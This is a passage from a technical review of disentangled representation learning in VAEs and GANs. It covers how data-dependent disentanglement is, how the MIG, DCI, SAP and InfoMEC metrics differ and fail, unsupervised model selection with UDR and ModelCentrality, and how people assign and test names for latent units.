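If VAEs succeed because the usual test images happen to suit them, a small change to those images should make VAEs fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) designed such a change in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They trained β-VAE several times and picked out a run that separated the factors well and one that mixed them. Another network then learned a faint pattern to add to each image, which made the images easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder from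 the separated one. The pattern depended only on the image's true factors, so the factors stayed the same. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes. As a control, they added random noise of the same size instead.

The table gives the average mutual information gap, another separation score with a maximum of 1, over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
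|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the designed pattern sharply lowered the score of every VAE, while random noise did not. The dSprites evidence is weaker because noise alone also lowered the scores of several methods, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the pattern did. Retuning the VAEs on 3D Shapes did not restore their scores. Stronger regularisation raised some scores, but only once the models began to shut down units needed to represent the true factors.

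PCL, which was unaffected, is not a VAE. It learns from the order of images in a sequence, information that a set of separate images lacks. SlowVAE also uses sequences, and there is a proof that its factors are identifiable, yet its score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Despite the proof, this VAE evidently still relied on the same convenient structure in the images.

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) goes further and attributes the separation to the data rather than to a special feature of the algorithm. On this account, the reconstruction loss implies a distance between images, and in the standard datasets this distance happens to follow the factors that the designers chose. The experiments with correlated and flow-shaped noise count against the stronger version of this claim, because they changed only the model and separation still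 fell. Separation also fell when Zietlow and colleagues changed only the data. It therefore requires both suitable data and a suitable model, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Zietlow and colleagues left open whether photographs have the structure that VAEs exploit. Some simple pictures already lack it. Imagine a blurry dot on a black background, whose light falls off from the centre as a bell curve. Making the dot slightly larger and making it slightly brighter both add light in much the same places. If $m$ is the image of the dot and $r$ its size, the angle between the two changes is given by

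$$\cos\theta = \frac{m\cdot\partial m/\partial r}{\|m\|\,\|\partial m/\partial r\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2},$$

so they are 45° apart instead of 90°, at every size and brightness. Most people would call size and brightness separate properties, but in this dataset they do not satisfy the first of Simon and colleagues' assumptions.

The second assumption concerns the collection of images more than the world. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated. A heated room on a mountain is still possible, so the assumption can hold if the dataset includes such rooms. The assumption fails if one factor completely determines another in the data. Correlated factors are fine in principle as long as the rare combinations occur, but a real dataset may have too few of them for a model to learn from.

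Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, examined hue and size. Some identifiability results rest on a stricter assumption than perpendicular effects, called *local isometry*: equal steps in any factor must change the image by equal amounts everywhere, once a single overall scale is set. Changing an object's hue alters every pixel it covers, whereas changing its size alters only a band around its edge. The strength of an effect grows with the square root of the number of altered pixels, so

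$$\text{effect of hue} \propto r, \qquad \text{effect of size} \propto \sqrt r .$$

When an object doubles in size, the effect of hue doubles, but the effect of size grows by a factor of only 1.41. No separate rescaling of hue and size removes this mismatch, even if the two factors are statistically independent. The mismatch also violates Allen's condition on strengths, because the effect of hue depends on size. Simon and colleagues allow strengths to vary, but their theorems assume that each factor runs along a line, whereas hue runs around a circle.

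Gupta and colleagues trained β-VAE on 100,000 images that varied only in hue and size. One unit tracked size, but the unit most closely related to hue covered only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image. This failure did not show in the model's overall separation scores, which were close to or above those of the alternative that Gupta and colleagues proposed.

That alternative, FactoMap, learns a grid of 800 typical images and describes each new image by the position of its closest match. The grid need not be flat. For hue and size it is a section of a cone, with hue running around it and size along it, so the circle of hues gets longer as objects get bigger. Changing the hue coordinate took an object through the whole colour circle from every starting image. On a scale where 1 means that a single coordinate determines the factor, FactoMap scored 0.89 for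 hue and 0.78 for size, while β-VAE scored 0.67 and 0.87. A flat grid and a cylinder both separated the factors less well than the cone. However, the user has to specify in advance that one factor is circular and how its circle grows with the other, and Gupta and colleagues have so far studied only two factors at a time.

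## Measuring separation and choosing a training run

β-VAE could fail on hue and still get a good separation score because such a score reduces the whole relation between latent units and factors to one number. Researchers use many of these scores, and they measure different things. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, distinguished three properties of a code. A code is *modular* if each unit responds to only one factor, *compact* if each factor sits in only one unit, and *explicit* if a reader can work out every factor's value from it. A code that stores an angle as a sine in one unit and a cosine in another can be modular but is not compact. A code with one unit for both size and brightness can be compact but is not modular.

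The main scores all require the true factor values, usually for thousands of images.

### FactorVAE's majority vote

Kim and Mnih introduced their score because the fixed-factor test of Higgins and colleagues had a flaw. On dSprites, they trained a β-VAE that encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but not rotation, and it still scored 100% on all four factors. The classifier could identify rotation as the shared factor whenever none of the three units encoding the other factors stayed constant.

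In their replacement, a program fixes one factor at a random value and encodes a batch of images that vary in everything else. It divides each unit's values by that unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset, then calculates the variance within the batch. If the fixed factor is size and the three units have variances of 0.02, 0.97 and 1.01, the first unit gets a vote for size because its variance is the lowest. After many batches, the program assigns each unit the factor for which it has the most votes. The score is the share of new batches in which the unit with the lowest variance is assigned to the fixed factor. The β-VAE that ignored rotation can no longer score more than about 75%, because the unit with the lowest variance in a rotation batch is already assigned to another factor.

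This rule allows a factor to have several units. If one unit encodes the sine of rotation and another the cosine, both stay constant when rotation is fixed, and a vote for either counts as correct. The rule is also lenient about leaks, because it depends only on which unit varies least, not on how much that unit still varies. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) compared a β-TCVAE that scored 0.774 with a β-VAE that scored 0.751. The β-VAE's units were clearly better separated in the traversals, despite its lower score.

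### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues wanted a score that needs no classifier. They calculate the mutual information between each unit and each factor and divide it by the factor's entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty about the factor that the unit removes. Suppose a model with three units gives these values for shapes that vary in size and rotation:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
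|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rotation | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) takes the difference between the two largest values in each row and averages it over the $K$ factors:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)} ,$$

where $v_k$ is a factor and $j_k$ is the unit that carries the most information about it. The gap is 0.70 for size and 0.02 for rotation, so the MIG is 0.36. This is a low score for a code in which each unit mainly serves one factor.

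A model that stores rotation as a sine and a cosine produces a row like the second one. The two units carry about the same amount of information about the angle, so the gap is close to zero even when both are cleanly separated from size. But Carbonneau and colleagues note that two units can describe an angle better than one. A single number has to jump when the angle completes a full turn and returns to zero, so two nearly identical pictures get very different codes. The sine and cosine change smoothly throughout the turn.

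Chen, Li and colleagues chose a gap for two reasons. If a code mixes the factors, several units carry some information about each one, and the gap shrinks. They also considered a second unit unnecessary for a factor that one unit already models reliably. The gap therefore penalizes using two units for the sine and cosine of the rotation angle, and it can reward a loss of information. If unit 3 stopped recording anything, the gap for rotation would rise to 0.40 and the MIG to 0.55, even though the code would contain less information about the angle.

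MIG can also fail to detect mixing, because it compares units only within a row. Suppose unit 1 had a value of 0.45 for both size and rotation, and the other units had values of 0. Both gaps, and therefore the MIG, would be 0.45, which is higher than the 0.36 of the code that keeps the two factors apart.

### DCI and SAP

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Disentanglement here means modularity, and completeness means compactness. Locatello and colleagues used a version that trains a set of decision trees to predict each factor from all the units, then measures how important each unit was for each prediction. This gives a table like the one above, with importance in place of mutual information.

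To calculate disentanglement, a program converts each column into shares that add up to 1 and finds their entropy $H_j$, scaled so that an even split over all factors gives 1. It then averages $1 - H_j$ over the units, with weights $\rho_j$ for each unit's share of the total importance:

$$\text{disentanglement} = \sum_j \rho_j\,(1-H_j).$$

Applying this formula to the mutual information table shows how it differs from MIG. Unit 2 has 18% of its total mutual information on size and 82% on rotation. The entropy of that split is 0.68, so the unit scores 0.32. The weighted average over the three units is 0.53. Completeness applies the same idea to the rows and comes to 0.36. Informativeness separately measures how accurately the trees predict the factors.

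Locatello and colleagues give a real example of the disagreement, from two models trained on 3D Shapes. A FactorVAE scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while a DIP-VAE-I scored 0.33 and 0.94. By eye, the two looked about equally well separated, with DIP-VAE-I perhaps slightly better. The metrics probably disagree because DIP-VAE-I tends to spread one factor over several units, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

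The *separated attribute predictability* (SAP) score, from the DIP-VAE paper by Kumar and colleagues, also measures compactness. A linear model predicts each factor from one unit at a time, and the score is the gap in accuracy between the best and second-best units, averaged over all factors. If the best unit predicts size with 90% accuracy and the next with 35%, the gap for size is 0.55. Like MIG, SAP does not penalise a unit for recording two factors.

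### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed a set of scores that keeps the three properties apart and bases them all on information. InfoMEC consists of InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. For InfoM, each unit's largest entry in the mutual information table is divided by the total of its column. With $n_s$ factors and $n_z$ active units, the average is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

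$$\text{InfoM} = \left(\frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_i \text{NMI}_{ij}}{\sum_i \text{NMI}_{ij}} - \frac{1}{n_s}\right)\Big/\left(1-\frac{1}{n_s}\right).$$

NMI stands for normalised mutual information. The three units in the example have ratios of 0.94, 0.82 and 0.90, which gives an InfoM of 0.77. InfoC applies the same calculation to the rows and comes to 0.49. InfoE measures how much of the uncertainty about each factor a linear model can remove using all the units together.

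No code can have perfect modularity and perfect compactness if it has more active units than factors. If every unit describes just one factor, at least one factor must have two or more units. Hsu and colleagues give modularity priority, and this choice affects which model ranks higher in their results. They gave every model twice as many units as the dataset had factors. Averaged over four datasets, their autoencoder with quantised units scored 0.76 on InfoM, their measure of modularity, and β-TCVAE scored 0.58. On InfoC, which measures compactness, β-TCVAE was ahead, with 0.59 against 0.50.

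They also changed how mutual information is estimated. Earlier studies usually sorted each continuous unit's values into bins, often 20, so the result depended on how the bins were drawn. InfoMEC instead uses distances between neighbouring data points. Hsu and colleagues criticise DCI for being similarly sensitive to settings such as the depth of its decision trees. Even so, InfoM and DCI disentanglement ranked models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings).

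### Codes that fool the scores

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested scores on codes they had built from known factors. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 when several units encoded one factor, for example as a sine and cosine. But it could also be high for codes that mixed the factors linearly, rising from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Comparing DCI scores between models with different numbers of units can therefore be misleading. For this reason, *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) left DCI out of a comparison between its own codes and the features of a larger pretrained network. It reported a MIG of 40% for its codes and 3% for the pretrained features.

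Small samples can also make scores unreliable. Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with one unit and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues got a score of 0.83 for a code of random noise with half as many units as images, because some unit will correlate with any factor by chance. They recommend reporting a random code's score alongside the model's. Locatello and colleagues found that most scores were stable with 10,000 labelled images but much less so with 100.

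Despite these problems, the older scores remain in use. *GDLAM* (2026), a model that learns codes for robot actions from video, reports modularity, MIG and DCI, calculated over groups of units instead of single ones. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) extends DCI to sequences such as video, which gives three of its ten scores. When a dataset has no full list of factors, *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) trains a probe to read one factor from the code, then alters the input in a way that should change only another factor. If the probe becomes less accurate, the code probably mixes the two. This test works on real data, but only for factors that someone knows how to alter.

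### What 14,000 models showed

Even with a perfect measure of separation, a researcher would still need to know which method and settings to use. Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE (β-VAE, its variant with rising capacity, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE) on eight datasets. They tried six strengths of the separating penalty for each method and trained every combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 14,400 models. All the models had ten latent units and the same convolutional network, so differences in architecture could not affect the comparison.

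The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

These averages combine very different results across datasets. For MIG, objective and strength explained 89% of the variance on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, but only 29% on a version of dSprites with noisy backgrounds. The figures also depend on the six strengths chosen for each method, and a different range might have favoured another method. Still, they make comparisons based on a few runs hard to interpret, since a gap between two methods may come from their seeds.

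The same study tested whether a good setting carries over. In each of 10,000 trials, a program used labels to find the highest-scoring setting for one seed, then compared a model with that setting and a new seed to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the selected setting did at least as well.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
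| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Labels helped a lot when the dataset and the score stayed the same. When both changed, the advantage almost disappeared, and counting ties as successes made the small advantage that remained look larger than it was. A researcher therefore cannot tune a model on dSprites and expect the same setting to work on unlabelled photographs. Good settings did, however, carry over from dSprites to a coloured version of it.

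Locatello and colleagues also checked four quantities that are available without labels: reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation of the samples. None of them tracked the separation scores consistently across datasets, so they could not reliably identify a well-separated run. A small labelled sample can guide the choice, but using one is a form of weak supervision.

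### Choosing the runs that agree: UDR

Duan and colleagues proposed comparing trained models with each other instead of with labels. Their method, *unsupervised disentanglement ranking* (UDR), assumes that well-separated codes of the same data resemble each other, while mixed codes differ from one another. They base this on the finding that a VAE's noise pushes units towards having perpendicular effects on the image. If the factors also differ in strength, runs with different seeds should learn the same axes, apart from the order and direction of the units.

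UDR has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings and many seeds per setting.
2. For each model, pick a number of others with the same setting and different seeds.
3. Encode the same images with both models in a pair and measure how strongly each unit of one matches each unit of the other.
4. Give each model the median of its pairwise scores.

The pairwise score is high when every informative unit has one strong match and no others. If $r$ stands for the strengths of a unit's matches, ignoring their sign, the unit contributes

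$$\frac{r_{\max}^2}{\sum r} ,$$

and the pair's score is the average over the informative units of both models. Two models that each have one unit for size and one for brightness score close to 1. If one of them instead stores the sum and difference of size and brightness, all the matches are about 0.7, and the score falls to $0.49/1.4 = 0.35$.

One advantage of UDR over labelled scores is that it does not require a single correct list of factors. A code may represent colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a labelled score will be lower for whichever version is missing from its list. UDR can be high for either version, as long as runs with different seeds learn the same one.

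Duan and colleagues tested the method on 5,400 models, including 3,600 from the study by Locatello and colleagues. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, UDR's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four labelled scores, or 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. This is close to the labelled scores' average correlation with each other, 0.67. UDR needed few comparisons. For β-VAE on dSprites, five comparisons per model gave a correlation of 0.51 with the fixed-factor score, and 45 gave 0.61.

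Agreement between seeds is only indirect evidence of separation. If every seed mixes two factors in the same way, UDR gives them all high scores. A good run among many bad ones gets a low score because no other run resembles it. UDR also does not penalise missing factors, and models that learned only some factors often scored higher than those that learned them all. Duan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing models that have the same number of informative units.

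### ModelCentrality

Lin and colleagues started from the same premise but used a different comparison, which also suits GANs. In their method, ModelCentrality, one model generates images from known codes, and a second model's encoder encodes those images. The method calculates the FactorVAE score as if the first model's codes were the true factors, then repeats the calculation with the models swapped. The average of the two scores measures the models' similarity. ModelCentrality selects the model with the highest average similarity to all the others.

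On dSprites, Lin and colleagues applied this to 76 InfoGAN-CR models with different settings. The first row of the table gives the average over 50 runs with settings tuned using labels. The other rows are for models selected without labels.

| Selection method | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tuned with labels | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| UDR | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

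ModelCentrality uses no labels, yet it beats tuning with them. On rendered teapots, the model it selected reached a FactorVAE score of 1.00, compared with 0.82 for the best tuned setting. But the comparison is uneven, because ModelCentrality picks a single run, while tuning picks a setting whose average includes its unlucky seeds. Using labels to pick the best single run would be a harder test.

UDR's rankings of the InfoGAN-CR models had almost no correlation with the labelled scores. Duan and colleagues had warned that their assumption might not hold outside VAEs. Lin and colleagues add that UDR compares codes linearly, so it can miss a match between two well-separated codes that are related nonlinearly. ModelCentrality improved less on UDR for models trained with FactorVAE. Its selections had a higher FactorVAE score than UDR's (0.84 against 0.81) but a lower MIG (0.37 against 0.40).

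Neither method can help if the pool contains no good model. The most central model in such a pool is only the most typical failure. In tests by Lin and colleagues, leading disentanglement methods failed to separate distance from angle when these determined a shape's position, and also failed on teapots turned freely in three dimensions.

### Do high scores predict success on later tasks?

Locatello and colleagues tested the simplest later task, predicting the true factors from the code. They trained classifiers on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled images. Higher separation scores went with more accurate predictions on the versions of dSprites and, to some extent, on 3D Shapes. The link was weak or absent on other datasets, such as rendered cars. Where it existed, it may have arisen because some scores partly measure how much information the code contains, and more information would help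 a classifier whether or not the units are separate.

To test whether separation reduces the number of labels a classifier needs, they divided its accuracy with 100 labels by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher separation scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The main exception was 3D Shapes, where models with high DCI or MIG did better when the classifier used decision trees. The ratio can also be misleading, because a code that is nearly useless at both sample sizes gets a high value. This happened with some models on a version of dSprites with pieces of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds.

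Chi and colleagues used a similar ratio in 2026 for their flow-matching model. On 3D Shapes, a classifier trained with 100 labels reached 89.0% of the accuracy it had with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for the earlier diffusion model DyGA. The gain is small, and the two models differ in more than how well they separate the factors.

The evidence is better for tasks that depend on how the code is arranged. Locatello and colleagues cite work by van Steenkiste and others in which models with separated codes needed fewer examples to learn visual puzzles about how factors change along a sequence of images. They also cite evidence that separation can limit the influence of a sensitive attribute on a classifier's predictions. UDR's ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with fairness on such a task, higher than the 0.72 average for labelled scores. The ranking also had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly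 a reinforcement-learning agent learned. The agent with the best-ranked model reached a 90% success rate in about 66% fewer steps than the agent with the worst-ranked model.

Results conflict on whether better separation helps models handle new combinations of familiar properties. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study of CLIP models in which models with higher scores on separation measures such as DCI were more accurate on unusual pairings of objects and attributes. This is a correlation across existing models, which may also differ in their training data. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes several earlier experiments in which well-separated codes did not guarantee success on new combinations, and in some of them the ability to combine factors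 was largely unrelated to the degree of separation. One possible reason is that a separation score measures only the code, while the decoder also has to learn how to draw a combination it has never seen.

*Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) shows a similar gap between what a code contains and what a later method can use. It trained models to separate factors in images of skin lesions, then tested eight ways of estimating from the code whether a prediction was reliable. Training changed the arrangement of the codes substantially, but seven of the eight estimates largely failed to reflect it. A probe trained with labels could still recover the relevant information from the same codes.

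## Working out by hand what each unit means

After a researcher chooses a well-separated model, someone still has to decide what each latent unit stands for. This step is called *post-hoc labelling*.

### Why training cannot supply the names

Suppose a β-VAE stores size in unit 3 and brightness in unit 7. Swapping the two units in the encoder, and the decoder's inputs to match, produces a model that generates the same images. The KL penalty is also unchanged, because it is a sum over units and every unit has the same prior. Reversing a unit's sign makes no difference either, because the penalty contains each unit's mean only as a square and the decoder can undo the reversal.

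The other objectives have the same symmetry. Total correlation and DIP-VAE's squared covariances stay the same when units are reordered or change sign. The ten categories of InfoGAN's code can correspond to the ten digits in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways, so someone had to match them by eye. Even the identifiability proofs don't determine the order and scale of the units.

With ten units and five factors, the first factor can occupy any of ten units, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on:

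$$10\times 9\times 8\times 7\times 6 = 30{,}240 .$$

Each of the five occupied units can also encode its factor in either direction, which multiplies the count by $2^5 = 32$ and gives 967,680 arrangements. If a new seed made all of them equally likely, a second training run would have about a one-in-a-million chance of repeating the first run's arrangement. A list of names made for one run therefore can't be relied on for the next.

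Identifying one arrangement takes $\log_2 967{,}680 \approx 19.9$ bits, or about twenty yes-or-no answers. That is very little information, but both it and the vocabulary have to come from outside the images. Zhu and colleagues point out that training without labels cannot even reveal which description of colour a user wants.

### From an active unit to a tested name

The first step is to find the units worth naming. In a VAE, these are the units whose KL penalty, averaged over the dataset, is clearly above zero. A GAN has no such penalty, so Zhu and colleagues move each unit from −4 to 4 in small steps and add up the changes in the picture, measured by the internal features of an image classifier. Units whose total exceeds a small threshold count as active.

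The next step is to run traversals. For β-VAE, Higgins and colleagues did this by encoding a real image, then moving one unit from −3 to 3 while holding the others at their encoded values. On photographs, they repeated this from several starting images. The starting images should differ in as many ways as possible, because traversals that all start from hearts don't show what a unit does to squares.

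Real images can supplement the generated ones. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used them to label the dimensions of an image network. For each dimension, 12 people saw a grid of 30 images and each suggested up to five labels. The top row held the images that scored highest, and the rows below held images from progressively lower percentiles, down to the 32nd. Real images don't contain a decoder's mistakes, but they differ from one another in many ways at once, whereas a traversal changes one unit at a time.

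A proposed name is most useful as a prediction, such as "raising unit 3 enlarges the object and changes nothing else". Testing it requires images that played no part in choosing the name, and there are two ways to use them:

- Encode images whose size is known, and check whether unit 3 follows size.
- Make new traversals of unit 3, and measure what changes in the output. On photographs, an attribute classifier can do the measuring. This is a network trained with labels to detect a property such as glasses.

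The first test can mislead when properties occur together. If large objects in the data are usually bright, a unit for brightness will also correlate with size. The second test would reveal the mistake, because raising the unit would brighten the object without enlarging it. The classifier should also measure properties that the name leaves out. The name "glasses" is accurate but incomplete if the unit adds glasses to 90 of 100 new faces but also makes 60 of them look older. The classifier may be wrong about some of those 60 if it was trained on photographs in which older people wear glasses more often, so a person should look at them.

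The record for each unit should include how the factor changes as the unit's value increases, the range over which the name holds, and any exceptions. An entry might read: "Size. Higher values give smaller shapes. Tested from −2 to 2. Below −1.5, hearts also rotate slightly."

Retraining the model means repeating the whole procedure. A shortcut is to compare the old and new models' units on the same images, as UDR does, and then give each old unit's name to the new unit that matches it best. This needs no labels, but the transferred names still need testing, because the new model may have split one factor across two units or merged two factors into one unit.

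### Matching units to factors with a few labels

If some images have labels for the factors, a program can propose the names from a table of 50 correlations, one for each pair of unit and factor, without trying all 967,680 arrangements. The sign of each correlation gives the unit's direction.

Picking the best unit for each factor separately can assign one unit twice. In this example, unit 1 has the highest correlation with both factors:

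| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Assigning each unit to only one factor avoids the clash. Giving size to unit 1 and brightness to unit 2 yields a total of 0.80, while the reverse yields a better total of 1.25. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly, even for large tables. However, they always return an assignment, which would hide any mixing of factors within a unit, and unit 1 may mix size and brightness here.

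Small samples also produce correlations by chance. With 100 labelled images, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated unit varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{99} \approx 0.10$. For one unit chosen in advance, its absolute value exceeds 0.20 about one time in twenty. But if a program searches ten independent, roughly normal units for the strongest correlation, the largest absolute value is typically 0.18 and exceeds 0.28 one time in twenty. This one-in-twenty threshold is 0.60 with 20 images and 0.09 with 1,000. If the program also searches 40 attributes, the threshold with 100 images rises from 0.28 to 0.37, so a correlation of 0.3 found this way gives almost no support for naming a unit.

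Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, studied how many labels the matching needs. Their linear method predicts each concept from all the units together, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unnecessary units to zero. If $\hat\beta_i^{\,j}$ stands for the weights that concept $i$ puts on unit $j$, the method picks the assignment $\pi$ with the largest total weight:

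$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \big\|\hat\beta_i^{\,\pi(i)}\big\| .$$

In one test, the units of an encoder trained on sequences of rendered 3D scenes were shuffled, and the task was to recover which unit matched which concept. The concepts included position, rotation, hue and lighting. The table gives the share of concepts matched to the wrong unit, averaged over 50 seeds.

| Labelled images | Rank correlation | Linear method | Neural network |
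|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 49% | 37% |
| 20 | 47% | 34% | 11% |
| 100 | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

About a hundred labels were enough for the better methods. Rank correlation's errors probably arose because it detects only relationships that keep rising or keep falling, and several of these factors are angles. The neural network was the most accurate here but took about 100 times as much computation as the linear method.

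Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the linear method finds the right matching with high probability, and that the number of labels it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of units. The proof requires correlations between units below about 0.07, though in simulations the method tolerated much higher ones. The theory also assumes that the units already correspond one to one with the concepts, which is a more serious restriction. An ordinary β-VAE may not meet this assumption, so the matching needs the same tests as a name proposed by eye.

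### Asking people to use the units

Naming a unit is of little use if people can't work with it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could. Participants saw a generated image, a target image and a set of unnamed sliders, one for each continuous unit. They had to move the sliders until the two images matched closely enough, and could skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people to succeed more often when they could work out what each slider did.

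The study had 195 participants, recruited online. Ninety worked with synthetic data, either dSprites or curves made from a line plus a wave, but only 30 of those 90 did the slider task. The other 105 worked with MNIST digits. Each result below comes from 15 people and a model with five units.

| Model | dSprites | Curves | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
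| InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors as sliders | 75% | 83% | – |

On the synthetic data, people reached a larger share of targets with models that had higher separation scores. This is rare direct evidence that the scores are related to human understanding. The MNIST results are less certain. Success rates varied so much between people that a sample of 15 per model is too small to distinguish InfoGAN from the plain autoencoder. Ross and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed all seven MNIST targets, which probably removed more people from the harder models and made those models look easier than they were.

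People could also succeed without understanding the units, by moving one slider at a time and watching the agreement score. In a separate study, Ross and colleagues asked ten students to think aloud while they worked on MNIST. The students resorted to this strategy when the units made no sense to them. With the model trained on digit labels, they more often chose a slider because they knew what it would do.

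The students could also type names next to the sliders. All five who used the five-unit models could name at least some units of β-TCVAE or of the model with digit labels. On average, only one in five could name a given unit of the plain autoencoder. For one unit of the model with digit labels, the suggestions included "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew", which broadly agree. When asked whether they understood what many of the digit-label model's units meant, students gave an average rating of 3.6 out of 5 with five continuous units, but only 2.4 with ten.

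A second task was closer to the usual way of naming units. The other 60 people in the synthetic study saw traversals or example images for one unit, then judged whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. This task did not separate good models from bad ones. On the curves, people who saw examples were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. In the think-aloud sessions, participants matched the new image to the most similar picture on the screen without forming any idea of what the unit meant, which may explain the result. Being able to read a traversal is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the unit.

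In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) studied how people use generated images to examine a separate classifier. Their tool, LAPEX, trains a β-VAE on the classifier's training images and lays out the β-VAE's code as a map. Users can click anywhere on the map, including between the real images, to see a generated picture and the classifier's prediction for it. Sixteen computer scientists each used LAPEX and a static map of real images, with digits in one condition and pictures of clothing in the other.

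When participants explained how an image would need to change for the classifier to put it in another class, they scored an average of 63% with the static map and 90% with LAPEX. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than a study of 16 people can reliably detect, so its size is uncertain. Participants did not have to name any latent units, so the result supports using generated images for comparison but provides little evidence about whether names are correct.

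The study also found that generated images can raise people's trust in a classifier where there are no real images. Participants ranked three regions of the map by how far they trusted the classifier there, and one of the regions contained no real images. Nine people ranked that region higher after seeing clean, confidently classified pictures generated for it. Five now trusted it more than a region where real images of different classes overlapped, and four trusted it more than a region with real images of a single class. A decoder can draw a convincing picture for a combination of values that never occurs in the data, so a traversal should mark where the real data end. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend displaying the distance to the nearest real image.

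### How names go wrong

The best-known error is giving a single name to a unit that changes several things. Someone could call β-VAE's blended age and sex unit either "age" or "sex", depending on which they were looking for. CelebA has labels for both, so an attribute classifier would quickly show that either name is incomplete. A less obvious case in the same experiment was a unit in the ordinary VAE that changed the fringe, baldness and head size. Someone who named it after looking at a few faces with full heads of hair would have missed its effect on baldness.

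The opposite error is to name units separately when they only make sense together, as the sine and cosine units for rotation do. In a pilot study by Ross and colleagues, a participant found that two units of a VAE each moved the shape diagonally. "Position" is a good name for the pair, though neither unit alone is "horizontal position".

A unit's effect can also depend on the starting image, even when the unit is a true factor. Each curve in the study by Ross and colleagues followed the formula

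$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5),$$

where the five numbers are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. If the amplitude $z_3$ is close to zero, changing the frequency $z_4$ has no visible effect, and an observer may conclude that the unit is idle. If the frequency is low and the phase is zero, $\sin(z_4 t)$ is close to $z_4 t$, so the curve is nearly a straight line with slope $z_1 + z_3 z_4$. Raising the amplitude then makes the line steeper, and the same observer would call the unit "slope". Participants had trouble with both cases. Only traversals from curves with larger waves reveal what the two units do.

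Some units have no good name. For one β-TCVAE unit, the students suggested "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0", which may all be attempts to describe the same change in a digit's shape. One student felt able to recognise what such units did, but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it". It is better to define such a unit by its traversal than by a word that doesn't fit.

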